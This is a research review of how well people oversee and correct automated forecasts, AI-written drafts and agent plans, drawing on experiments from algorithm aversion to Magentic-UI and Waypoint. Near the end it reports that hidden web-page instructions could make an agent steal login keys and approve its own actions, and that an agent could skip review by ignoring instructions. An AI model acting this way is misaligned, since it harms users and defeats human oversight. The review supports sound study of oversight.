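Most real models make visible mistakes, so a remedy has to work on people who know the model is imperfect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tried letting people change the forecasts. In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a national math test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as home region and favorite subject. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told everyone its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy.

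In three of the four conditions, people first chose between using the model for all 20 students and relying on their own forecasts. Those who chose their own forecasts never saw the model's. In the fourth condition, everyone saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked.

| Condition | What people could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model | Average change, in percentiles |
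|---|---|---|---|
| Can't change | Nothing | 32% | None |
| Adjust by 10 | Move each one by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.7 |
| Change 10 | Replace up to 10 of the 20 | 73% | 5.3 |
| Use freely | Change any of them by any amount | No choice offered | 8.2 |

People who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by less than 5 on average. All three groups that could change forecasts made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses than the "can't change" group. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the difference to how many people used the model, since people in the "can't change" group were no worse at forecasting than anyone else.

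In the "use freely" group, nobody's average error exceeded 28 percentiles, whereas some people who worked alone did much worse. Seeing the model's forecast first probably anchored the "use freely" group. Anchoring helped here, though it usually counts as a bias, because the model's forecasts were better than most people's own guesses.

The "can't change" condition is more restrictive than binary review, because participants made a single decision about 20 forecasts they had not yet seen. The equivalent for the shop would be deciding on Monday whether to send the week's emails exactly as the agent writes them or to write them all by hand. Some of the people who refused the model might have accepted most of its forecasts if they had reviewed them one at a time.

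### How little control is enough

Dietvorst and colleagues' working paper contains four studies, and the article published in 2018 contains three. The article's main text leaves out the working paper's Study 2, on airline passengers, and points to a supplement for a replication on a different task. Studies 3 and 4 of the working paper became Studies 2 and 3 of the article.

In the article's Study 2, 816 people recruited online made the same test-score forecasts under different limits. Of those who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. This rose to 71% both for people who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles and for those who could adjust them by up to 5, and to 68% for those with a limit of 2. People with the limit of 2 moved the forecasts by 1.3 percentiles on average. All three groups that could adjust the forecasts were again more accurate than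 the group that couldn't.

A change of 2 percentiles makes almost no difference to a forecast that is typically off by 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but care much less about how much they have. They acknowledge that they may have missed a small effect of the limit, and they didn't test limits below 2 or above 10 percentiles.

This is useful to a company that wants its staff to use an accurate model, but it is less reassuring for oversight, because a limit that satisfies people can still stop them from fixing a serious mistake. If a forecast is 40 percentiles too high, someone who may adjust it by at most 2 can only reduce the error to 38.

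### Limited and free adjustment

Giving people more freedom to adjust forecasts has its own drawback, which first appeared in the airline study. In that study, 1,040 people forecast how US states ranked by number of departing passengers, with help from a model that was off by 4.3 ranks on average. The share who chose the model was 47% among people who couldn't change its forecasts, 75% among those who could move each one by up to 5 ranks, and 77% among those who could replace any 10 of the 20 forecasts. Yet those who could replace ten forecasts were no more accurate overall than those who could change nothing.

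Dietvorst and colleagues found two causes for the worse forecasts of people who could replace ten of the model's forecasts. These people changed the forecasts they replaced by 4.2 ranks on average, almost as much as the model's typical error, while people who could change each forecast by at most 5 ranks changed theirs by 1.8. Those who chose not to use the model, even though they could have replaced ten of its forecasts, also forecast unusually badly, perhaps because they were more careless to begin with.

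The article's Study 3 compared limited and free adjustment over two rounds of ten test-score forecasts, with 818 people. In the first round, half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. People learned their average error and then chose a method for the second round. Everyone could pick the model alone or their own forecasts alone, and the third option was limited adjustment for some people and free adjustment for others.

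| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.5 |

The gap between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance, so limited adjustments had no measurable effect on accuracy. Free adjustment made the forecasts about 2 percentiles worse. People picked their own methods, so the groups may have differed in skill or care. But in the first round, which assigned methods at random, free adjusters also did worse than people who had to use the model unchanged, and limited adjusters fell in between.

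People didn't seem to resent the limit. Those who had worked under it were as satisfied as those who had adjusted freely, and about half of each group chose to keep working the same way.

Being able to adjust the forecasts also made people more willing to rely on the model alone. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to change the forecasts chose the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had to use them unchanged. Part of this gap may have arisen because the second group made no forecasts of their own in the first round and so got no feedback on their ability. Still, a company that introduced editing as a safeguard might find that its reviewers trusted the system more and gradually stopped editing.

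Dietvorst and colleagues also claimed in their working paper that people who can adjust a model are more forgiving when it errs. After feedback, satisfaction fell among participants who couldn't adjust the model but not among those who could. They left this out of the published article. Between the two satisfaction ratings, participants had also learned about the other available methods, and the researchers couldn't tell whether that or the feedback had changed the ratings.

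### Two replications

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated the first experiment with a different task. They asked 280 people to predict how many bikes customers would rent in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. Rentals averaged 190 an hour, and the model was off by about 80. When people couldn't change the model's predictions, 51.1% chose to use it. When they could move each prediction by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% did.

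People who could change the predictions were also more accurate. The average error was 128.3 bikes for people who couldn't change them, 109.5 for those who could change them by up to 50 bikes, and 100.0 for those who saw every prediction and could change it freely. The difference between the last two is not statistically significant, and all three groups did worse than the model, whose average error was 80.

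These figures may still be consistent with the finding that limits help, because a quarter of the people with the 50-bike limit had turned the model down and were forecasting without it, whereas everyone in the free group saw its predictions. The published averages allow a rough correction for this difference. If the people who refused the model did equally badly in both conditions, their average error was about 179 bikes, and the people who used the model with limited adjustments had an average error of about 85. That is lower than the free group's 100, which agrees with the earlier results. A limit on adjustments seems to help people who use the model, while showing the predictions to everyone helps those who would otherwise have ignored them.

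Sixty-eight people beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues infer that seeing a prediction lets people find and correct its faults. Luck could explain part of this result. Someone who changes each prediction only slightly will have nearly the same error as the model, so a few lucky changes are enough to beat it, while someone forecasting alone starts with a much larger error. The free group's average error of 100 also means that its members' changes did more harm than good overall.

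The experiment also tested graphs that showed how the model used each piece of information, such as the effect of temperature on rentals. Half of the participants saw them. Of these, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The graphs' effect on accuracy was also too small to confirm. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed almost 1,300 people to detect such a small effect reliably.

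The evidence for the basic effect is mixed. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the experiment on two online recruitment platforms. They say their results only partly confirm that adjustable predictions reduce aversion, and they report problems with reproducibility. They also gave people control over how the model was built. Letting people choose the training algorithm made them more willing to use the model, but letting them change its inputs did not, and combining control over the model with control over its predictions was no better than either alone. In an earlier account of the work, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), they note that involving users does not always make them rely on the model more.

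### When everyone already uses the model

The experiments so far mix two effects. The right to adjust makes more people use the model, and their adjustments change its forecasts. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, largely separated these effects by removing the option of working alone. Their 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich, made the same test-score forecasts. Before each block of five students, they chose forecasts from either the model or another person. The researchers had selected the two sets to be almost identical, and told participants that the sources were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the forecasts unchanged, while the other could alter them without limit.

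People in the first group chose the model 66% of the time, and being allowed to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points. But since the alternative was just as good, using the model more couldn't improve accuracy, and the adjustments slightly reduced it. The average error was 17.4 percentiles without adjustment and 18.0 with it. People who could adjust were still more confident in what they submitted, rating their confidence at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who couldn't.

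People also failed to concentrate their adjustments on the worst forecasts. Sele and Chugunova looked separately at the worst quarter of the forecasts, those at least 26 percentiles from the truth. People changed 60% of these and 64% of the others. When they made a change, it averaged 9.6 percentiles for the worst forecasts and 11.3 for the rest. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors did not work as an "emergency brake".

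The task made that job very hard because participants had the same nine facts as the model and received no feedback as they worked. A large error often means that a student did much better or worse than similar students, and participants could not have seen that on the screen. Overseers are in a better position when they have information that the model lacks, as professional forecasters sometimes do, or when they read a draft with a visible mistake, although people can miss those too.

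### Good models and bad ones

Whether the right to adjust improves accuracy therefore depends mainly on what people would have done without it. The errors from the second round of Study 3 allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose that people working alone are off by 24.5 percentiles and the model by 18.2, and that adjustments neither help nor hurt. If 32% of people use the model, as in the "can't change" group of Study 1, the average error is 22.5. If 76% use it, the error falls to 19.7, entirely because more people are using a model that is more accurate than they are.

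By the same arithmetic, using a bad model more often increases error. If the model were off by 30 percentiles and nobody knew it, raising its use from 32% to 76% would increase the average error from 26.3 to 28.7. People allowed to adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by about 5. Even if every change went in the right direction, the error among those who used the model could fall only to 25, which is still worse than working alone.

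None of these experiments tests how people use a poor model when they don't know its accuracy. The models were at least as good as the typical participant, and the researchers accurately told people the models' average error. Dietvorst and colleagues caution that people may refuse to use a much worse model even if they can adjust it. Refusing protects people only if they know how bad the model is, and an overseer checking a new AI system often doesn't know this.

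The effect may extend to poor sources. In a supplementary study with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants the forecasts of an earlier participant with no special expertise, in place of the model's. Letting people adjust the forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share who accepted the earlier participant's from 21% to 41%, a similar increase to the model's, from 46% to 69%. But the researchers had described both sources as equally accurate, so the study didn't test how people would respond to a source that was worse than they believed.

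Bad advice can mislead people. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and found that incorrect support affected their judgments. But the researchers varied whether participants saw the support before or after making their own judgment, not whether they could edit it. To test the danger directly, researchers would have to give people a model that is worse than their own judgment, without telling them so, and randomly assign who may adjust its forecasts.

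## Whether people who edit drafts catch planted errors

The people who adjusted forecasts had little chance of telling which ones were badly wrong, but a written draft can contain mistakes that a qualified reader would recognize. Researchers can plant such mistakes, ask experts to edit the drafts, and count how many remain.

Biro and colleagues (2025) did this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician received 18 messages from fictitious patients, with an AI-written reply to each, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

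- One misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed about two thirds of the four bad drafts on average, though one caught all four. At least 13 physicians missed any given error, and only five flagged the ketoacidosis.

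Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, at most nine people, sent each bad draft unedited. At least 13 missed the error in each one, so at least four changed something else and left the error in place, like the overseer who extends the discount but overlooks the opt-outs. In a log of edits, these replies would look carefully reviewed.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no planted error, so a physician who approved everything would have been right 78% of the time. In a real inbox, errors may be rarer and physicians may find it harder to stay vigilant. But they may also read more carefully when a real patient is waiting for the answer. More than 100 health systems already use AI to help answer patients' messages.

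### Why edited replies stay close to the draft

*The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023) is an older experiment that shows how a draft affects the rest of the reply. It used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Six oncologists each wrote replies to 26 fictional patients from scratch, then edited GPT-4's drafts for 26 others without knowing where the drafts came from. Both stages used the same 100 cases, but no doctor saw a case twice.

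The doctors judged 58% of the drafts acceptable without changes. In 12 of 156 cases (7.7%), they thought that sending the draft unedited could cause severe harm or, in one case, death. They changed these drafts more than the others. But the same doctors edited and rated the drafts, and the researchers had planted no errors, so we can't tell from the study whether the doctors overlooked any dangers.

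Replies written from scratch averaged 34 words, compared with 169 for the drafts and 160 for the edited versions. Chen and colleagues also sorted the content of every reply into ten categories. The edited replies showed no statistical difference from the drafts, while the replies written from scratch differed clearly from both. Doctors writing from scratch were more likely to tell the patient to come in, or to say what they would do next. Doctors who edited kept most of the draft's explanations and advice on self-care. They sometimes added phrases such as "to come in", but such phrases were still less common than in replies written from scratch.

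The doctors rated 34% of the cases as medically severe when editing a draft and 22% when writing from scratch, so having a draft didn't make them take the cases less seriously.

Anchoring can explain this pattern. A doctor writing from scratch has to decide what the patient most needs to hear, whereas one editing a draft can stop as soon as it is acceptable. Many different replies would be acceptable, so the reply the doctor sends depends heavily on the draft they started with.

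Anchoring also makes different editors' versions more alike. Chen and colleagues measured how much two doctors agreed on what to include in a reply to the same patient, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.10 for replies written from scratch and 0.52 for edited ones. More consistent care may be a benefit. But if two overseers separately edit the shop's email into nearly the same text, their agreement is weak evidence that the text is right, because both started from the agent's version.

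### Where editing worked well

Anchoring does less harm when the draft is good and the editor can easily check it. For *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, Green, Heer and Manning (2013) hired 48 professional translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German, to translate 27 English sentences from Wikipedia. They translated some from scratch and for the others started with Google Translate's version, which they could change or delete.

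Starting with the machine's version saved time in all three languages, and raters ranked the edited translations higher than the unaided ones. The edited translations were also closer to the machine's wording. Anchoring therefore didn't prevent an improvement in quality.

The translators had an advantage over Biro's physicians because everything they needed to check a suggestion was on the same screen, in an English sentence that averaged 22 words. Even so, earlier translation studies had mixed results on how editing affected quality, and some found slightly more errors after editing. Green and colleagues' raters chose the better of two translations and didn't count mistakes, so an edited translation could win with a mistake still in it.

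Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, counted the errors in 217 dictated medical notes from two American health systems. Software turned each doctor's dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The errors were the software's own, not planted. In one note it turned "Rapamune", a drug that suppresses the immune system, into "Verapamil", a heart drug. In another it added a "no", so the patient was recorded as having no obstruction. The researchers found the errors by comparing each version with their own transcript of the recording.

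| Version of the note | All errors | Missing words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 8,161 | 2,829 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 174 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 328 | 133 | 21 | 7.8% |

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-written medical notes, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a real difference. Most of the fall came from the transcriptionists, who cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%. The doctors then removed about half of the rest.

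Transcriptionists correct text for a living and normally have the recording to check it against. They also had good reason to expect mistakes, since 96% of the notes they received contained at least one. Biro's physicians had only the patient's message and their own medical knowledge to check each draft against, and most of the drafts contained no errors.

The signing doctors are therefore the closer comparison. They reduced clinically significant errors by 49% and other errors by only 27%, so they were better at finding what mattered than the people in Sele and Chugunova's forecasting experiment, who changed good forecasts as readily as bad ones. Unlike an overseer checking an agent's proposal, the doctors knew what they had meant to say, though half of them signed more than 23 hours after the corrected text came back.

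Even people who read only to find errors miss some. When two of Zhou's researchers marked the same 33 notes separately, each missed about 22% of the errors the other had found. Most of the missed errors were trivial, but the true number of errors in the notes was probably somewhat higher than the published counts.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

In one note, a doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, a strong painkiller, every four hours "PRN" (as needed). The software dropped "PRN", leaving a line that looked like an ordinary prescription. Neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor corrected it, so the signed note prescribed a regular dose.

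Omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements because the reader has nothing on the screen to check. An attentive overseer can question an email that offers a discount for 300 days, since the number is in the text. To notice that the email lacks an unsubscribe link, the overseer has to remember that such emails need one. O'Kane and colleagues likewise note that finding an omission in medical notes means recognizing what is absent. Anchoring makes omissions even harder to catch, because someone who reads a draft to see whether it is acceptable has less reason to think about what else it could have included.

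Omissions are common in AI-written notes. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI systems left out clinically relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences, while 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained something invented. Reviewers classed 44% of the inventions as capable of causing major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

The evidence that people are worse at catching omissions than other errors is fairly weak. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the signing doctors reduced missing words by 24% and all other errors by 32%. The difference is in the expected direction but modest, and many of the missing words didn't matter.

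In Biro's experiment, physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. With four errors and 20 physicians, the experiment was too small to detect a moderate gap. The errors also differed in other ways. A reply that overlooks a child's medical emergency ought to alarm a physician more than a misspelled drug name, and that alarm may have offset the difficulty of noticing an omission.

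People also leave things out when they write without a draft. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers audited 50 AI-written drafts and found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who edited the draft with the invention, only the least experienced left it in. The same physicians had also written notes by hand for the six cases with omissions, and 21 of those 36 notes lacked the same item as the AI draft. The physicians may have thought the missing items were unimportant, but writing from scratch would have restored them less than half the time.

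The gap between catching false content and catching omissions is much clearer in AI reviewers. Fox and colleagues found that AI reviewers reliably noticed false or altered content in medical notes but did little better than chance on omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and all seven that no system caught were omissions.

### Fluent text gets less editing

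How much people edit also depends on whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit three research abstracts each. The researchers randomly assigned them either published, human-written abstracts or GPT-4o's versions of them, and told only some participants which kind they had. They then picked one of each participant's abstracts at random and paid a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted it. The table shows the average edit distance in characters.

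| Text to edit | Source not disclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 310 | 248 |
| Written by AI | 245 | 211 |

When participants didn't know the source, they changed the AI text about a fifth less than the human text. They rated the AI text slightly more readable (73 out of 100, against 68), and people generally made fewer changes to texts they found readable. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the AI text more heavily than the human text. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognize the peculiarities of AI prose, while others mistake its fluency for quality.

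Labeling text as AI-written did not lead people to edit it more. Their edits averaged 211 characters with the label and 245 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Disclosing who wrote the text did reduce edits to human-written text, perhaps because people hesitate to rewrite another researcher's work.

Chen and colleagues' study appears to contradict this, since its oncologists made larger changes to drafts they believed a machine had written. But the researchers didn't assign those beliefs at random, so a poor draft may have needed more editing and also looked more machine-written.

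Hazra and colleagues planted no errors, so their experiment measures effort and can't show whether lighter editing let mistakes through. In each of the four groups, reviewers accepted between 71% and 77% of the edited abstracts, and the differences were too small to rule out chance. The lighter editing still matters to a developer who treats unedited text as approved. If people leave a passage alone because it reads smoothly, a model trained on their edits may learn to write smoothly whether or not the content is right.

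### Editing and binary review on the same drafts

None of these studies isolates the effect of editing. All the physicians in Biro's study could edit. Chen and colleagues and Green and colleagues compared editing with writing from scratch, Zhou and colleagues followed notes from one stage of correction to the next, and Hazra and colleagues varied the source of the text. To find out whether being able to edit helps people catch errors, researchers would have to give two groups the same drafts with the same planted errors and randomly choose which group may edit and which may only accept or reject. They would need to count both the errors that get through and the sound drafts that reviewers reject.

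Biro's figures show why the outcome is hard to predict. For each bad draft, between 55% and 65% of the physicians changed something, but at most 35% fixed the error. If editing had not been allowed, and everyone who made a change had instead rejected the draft and written a new reply, they would have stopped more than half of the bad drafts. Their own replies would also have been at least partly free of the draft's anchoring.

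But a physician who disliked only the wording might well have accepted the draft to avoid starting again, and the error would then have gone out under either kind of review. Binary review could even let through errors that physicians did notice. Correcting a misspelled drug name takes a few seconds, but a busy physician who must either accept the draft or write the whole reply might decide that the patient will understand the name anyway.

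## Prototypes that let people and machines share a plan

Most people in the drafting experiments saw the machine's work only once it was finished. A person can also step in earlier, while the task is still a plan or after some of the steps have run. Researchers have built mixed-initiative systems for this since the 1990s, first for calendars and train routes and later for agents that browse the web.

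### When to act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that looked for meetings in a user's email. It could fill in a calendar appointment that the user could edit before saving, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

LookOut chose by expected utility, the average value of an option over the possible cases. It first estimated the probability p that the user wanted help with scheduling. Suppose the outcomes have these values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

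| LookOut's choice | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Acting is then worth 1.0p + 0.4(1 − p) on average, and doing nothing is worth 0.4p + 1.0(1 − p). Let b be the benefit of acting when the user wants help (1.0 − 0.4) and c the cost of acting when the user doesn't (1.0 − 0.4). Acting is better when pb is greater than (1 − p)c, which means that p must exceed the threshold

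p* = c / (b + c).

Here b and c are both 0.6, so p* is 50%.

The same formula works for asking. Compared with doing nothing, asking gains 0.4 if the user wants help and loses 0.2 otherwise, so it is better when p exceeds one third. Compared with asking, acting gains 0.2 if the user wants help and loses 0.4 otherwise, so it is better when p exceeds two thirds. LookOut would do nothing below one third, ask between one third and two thirds, and act above that. Asking carries a penalty in this model, whereas the robot in the off-switch game can consult the human without one.

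The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else and an unwanted appointment is worth only 0.1, the threshold between acting and doing nothing rises from 50% to 60%. Users could set the values or the thresholds themselves.

One of Horvitz's twelve principles is that users should be able to refine a system's results efficiently. His equations don't include editing, but the same arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose LookOut gets the hour wrong in half of its appointments. If the user could only accept or discard an appointment, and had to re-enter each discarded one by hand (an outcome worth 0.4), acting on a real request would be worth 0.7 on average and p* would be 67%. If the user can correct the hour, and a corrected appointment is worth 0.9, the average rises to 0.95 and p* falls to 52%. Easy editing therefore justifies acting on weaker evidence,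 provided the user notices when the hour is wrong.

Another principle is to do less when uncertain. If LookOut couldn't identify a date, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. It kept learning from whether people opened the calendar after reading a message and how long they spent reading first. Horvitz doesn't describe any learning from users' corrections to appointments, or any test of whether users spotted incorrect appointments.

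### Amending a transport plan by turns

Researchers at the University of Rochester built planning assistants that people could talk to. *TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) described one that planned train routes between North American cities. In one session, the user asked for a route from Atlanta to Syracuse via Charleston and Pittsburgh. The program drew a route through Cincinnati and warned of construction delays there. The user asked to go via Charleston and Buffalo instead, and the program redrew the route.

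Users could amend a route by speech, keyboard or mouse. The program treated each amendment as a new constraint and planned again, preferably changing the existing route as little as possible. It also proposed a complete route as soon as it could, without waiting for every requirement. Ferguson and colleagues compared this to a committee that starts from a "straw man" because a concrete proposal focuses the discussion. A concrete proposal can also narrow what people consider, as it did for the doctors who edited AI-written replies.

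The researchers weakened the route planner so that users would have to intervene. It could handle only short stretches and picked among paths at random. Even so, 16 students with two minutes of video training completed the task in 73 of 80 sessions. People could evidently repair a poor planner's routes on easy problems, but the result doesn't show that they would improve a good planner's routes.

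The next version was meant to make routes easier to change. Stent and Allen (1997), in *TRAINS-96 System Evaluation*, analyzed 64 sessions with 16 people, each of whom had to get three trains to three cities. Users missed the goal in 17 sessions, not counting crashes. In seven of those, they had reached the goal but lost it while trying to change a route. One person finished a task in two minutes, then spent seven more trying to change one route. Some users tried five or six ways of asking for a change, and the program still did not make it. The researchers later fixed a bug that caused part of the trouble, but the failures still show that an editing feature can make results worse if the machine misinterprets the edits.

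*TRIPS* (Ferguson and Allen, 1999) presented a successor for harder transport problems. Its test setting, described in *The Pacifica Domain* (Ferguson and Allen, 1998), let researchers measure a plan's quality and raise the difficulty until the program couldn't solve the problem alone.

### Cocoa's shared document

Language models made it possible to write plans as ordinary sentences, which people can edit without learning a special notation. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts such a plan inside a document editor for scientists. A researcher highlights a question in their notes, and the agent suggests several plans for answering it, with steps such as searching for papers and summarizing them. The researcher picks one and can then rewrite, add or delete steps, or assign any step to themselves or the agent.

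The researcher can keep making changes while the plan runs. The agent can pause after each step, and it always stops at a step assigned to the researcher. If the agent returns a list of papers, the researcher can remove some and add others, and later steps use the corrected list. The researcher can also go back, change a step and rerun it. When a change makes the later steps incoherent, the agent replaces them with new ones. Some users would have liked to keep the old steps for reference.

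In a laboratory study, 16 researchers worked on questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chat window connected to the same agent. They completed 86 steps in Cocoa, after editing 28 of them and reassigning 15. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. Ratings of ease of use and general usefulness didn't differ significantly. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which feature made the difference, because the chat version had no editable plan.

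With Cocoa, participants spent 34% of the session only reading the agent's output and 15% correcting it, compared with 54% and 3% in chat. Feng and colleagues see this as a shift from passive consumption to active engagement. It could also mean that people read less of what they didn't change, and the study didn't count the mistakes participants missed.

Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week. In the laboratory, most had given every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and for lack of time. During the week they kept more steps for themselves, such as reading papers closely or working out a project's main idea. One person often kept the last step because it concerned the new part of the project and they didn't trust the agent with it. A short laboratory session can therefore mislead researchers about how people will divide the work.

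### Magentic-UI's plans, takeovers and approvals

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, presented a Microsoft prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The user can intervene in three ways:

- **Before the work starts**, they can edit the plan's steps or describe a change in words. The agent produces a new version, and the cycle repeats until the user accepts one.
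- **While the agent works**, they can pause it, send it new instructions or take over its browser. They then tell the agent what they changed and let it continue.
- **Before a risky action**, they can approve or disapprove. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system always requests approval for the first type, and a second model decides whether to request it for the second.

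Someone running the discount campaign could therefore edit the plan to cut the mailing from 240 customers to 60. They could answer the approval request only with yes or no, but they could also take over the browser and change the email there.

Twelve people tried the system for an hour each, running three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and working out the savings from annual aquarium passes. Seven edited plans to reflect their preferences. Three were disappointed that the agent didn't incorporate their changes, and four wanted a third option besides approving or disapproving. Three found it excessive to have to approve the new plan after requesting a change. The agent also often did more within a step than the step described, so even a carefully edited plan didn't fully determine its actions.

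One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website. They could have corrected the agent in several ways but decided to trust its answer.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system on 162 questions with a language model playing the user. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question. The test covered the whole collaboration, so editing the plan may not have been the main cause of the improvement. The simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent gave none, and accidentally revealed the answer in about 6% of the others. Accuracy was 42.6% when the simulated user was a stronger model without the plans.

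### AgentClick's rewrites with reasons

Many agents run in a terminal, a text-only window where correcting one sentence may mean typing an instruction. In *AgentClick*, Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026) moved the user's review of the agent's proposals to a web page, with a different layout for each kind of proposal. In an email, the user can edit or delete a single paragraph, or ask the agent to rewrite it. In a plan, they can reorder or remove steps and add conditions to them. In code, they can approve some changes and send others back. They do this before the agent acts, and the agent continues from the revised version.

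If the user gives a reason for an edit, AgentClick saves the reason in a text file that the agent reads in later sessions. The model's weights don't change. Gao and colleagues' CIPHER also stored preferences as text, but it had to infer the reason for each edit. A stated reason could keep the agent from learning some wrong lessons. If the file says that the shop extended its discount to 45 days because the warehouse flooded, the agent has a reason to return to 30 days once the warehouse reopens.

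Zhuang and colleagues demonstrated the system on three tasks but didn't run a controlled user study. In one demonstration, the user added two conditions to a plan for training an image classifier, including one to save a copy of the model every ten rounds, and the agent followed the revised plan. In another, the user asked for a lighter style with emoji in one paragraph of an email, and the agent wrote its next email that way without a reminder. This doesn't show that the agent can tell when a preference no longer applies, since the recipient of the next email might have preferred a formal reply. In the third, the user edited and approved an email from a phone while the agent ran on a remote server.

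AgentClick connects to an agent through written instructions to submit proposals and wait for review. This makes it easy to add to existing agents, but an agent that ignored the instructions would presumably skip the review.

### From using a feature to preventing harm

Studies with a dozen or so people can show that people use a feature and where it confuses them, but not that sharing a plan makes outcomes safer. None of the user studies of these systems planted hazards in the plans to test this.

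Being able to edit a plan does not guarantee that people will read it carefully. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, interviewed ten software practitioners before building their own plan editor, and six described skimming plan reviews, limiting their time on them or passing through them.

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI against 24 attacks, such as fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded with the standard settings. Those settings included approval requests, but also a browser that held none of the user's passwords and an isolated environment that limited the damage even if a user approved a harmful action. The test therefore doesn't show how well people judge such requests, or whether editing plans helped.

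When the researchers switched these protections off, hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent steal private login keys. The instructions could also make it log in to its own control page and approve its own actions, leaving the user nothing to review.

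## Controlled comparisons of editable plans

Three experiments go further than the user studies of Cocoa and Magentic-UI, because the researchers also examined the plans, the errors or the finished work. In two, the comparison group could ask for changes by chat, and in the third it had to use the plan as written, so none compares editing with binary review.

### How Waypoint presents a plan

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have a plan mode, in which the agent studies a program's files and writes a plan before changing any code. The developer usually reads the plan as one long message and asks for changes by chat. Practitioners interviewed by Felder and colleagues found it awkward to refer to one part of such a plan, and found that a polished plan could hide a bad assumption. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's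 wiki.

Waypoint, a code editor extension, makes the same agents write a more structured plan. The agent labels each assumption with its support, which may be a project file, an outside source, a check it will run later, or nothing. For each important decision, it gives a reason and the alternatives it rejected. Each phase of the plan ends with acceptance criteria, some for the agent to test and some for a person to judge. Waypoint keeps details that only the agent needs collapsed.

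The developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or decision, edit the text, or add and remove acceptance criteria. They then send everything back to the agent for a new version or accept the plan, which starts the coding. Waypoint treats an assumption as accepted unless the developer rejects it, because Felder and colleagues wanted to avoid a series of compulsory confirmations that people would click through. The drawback is that an assumption nobody read looks the same as one the developer approved.

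### What developers asked for

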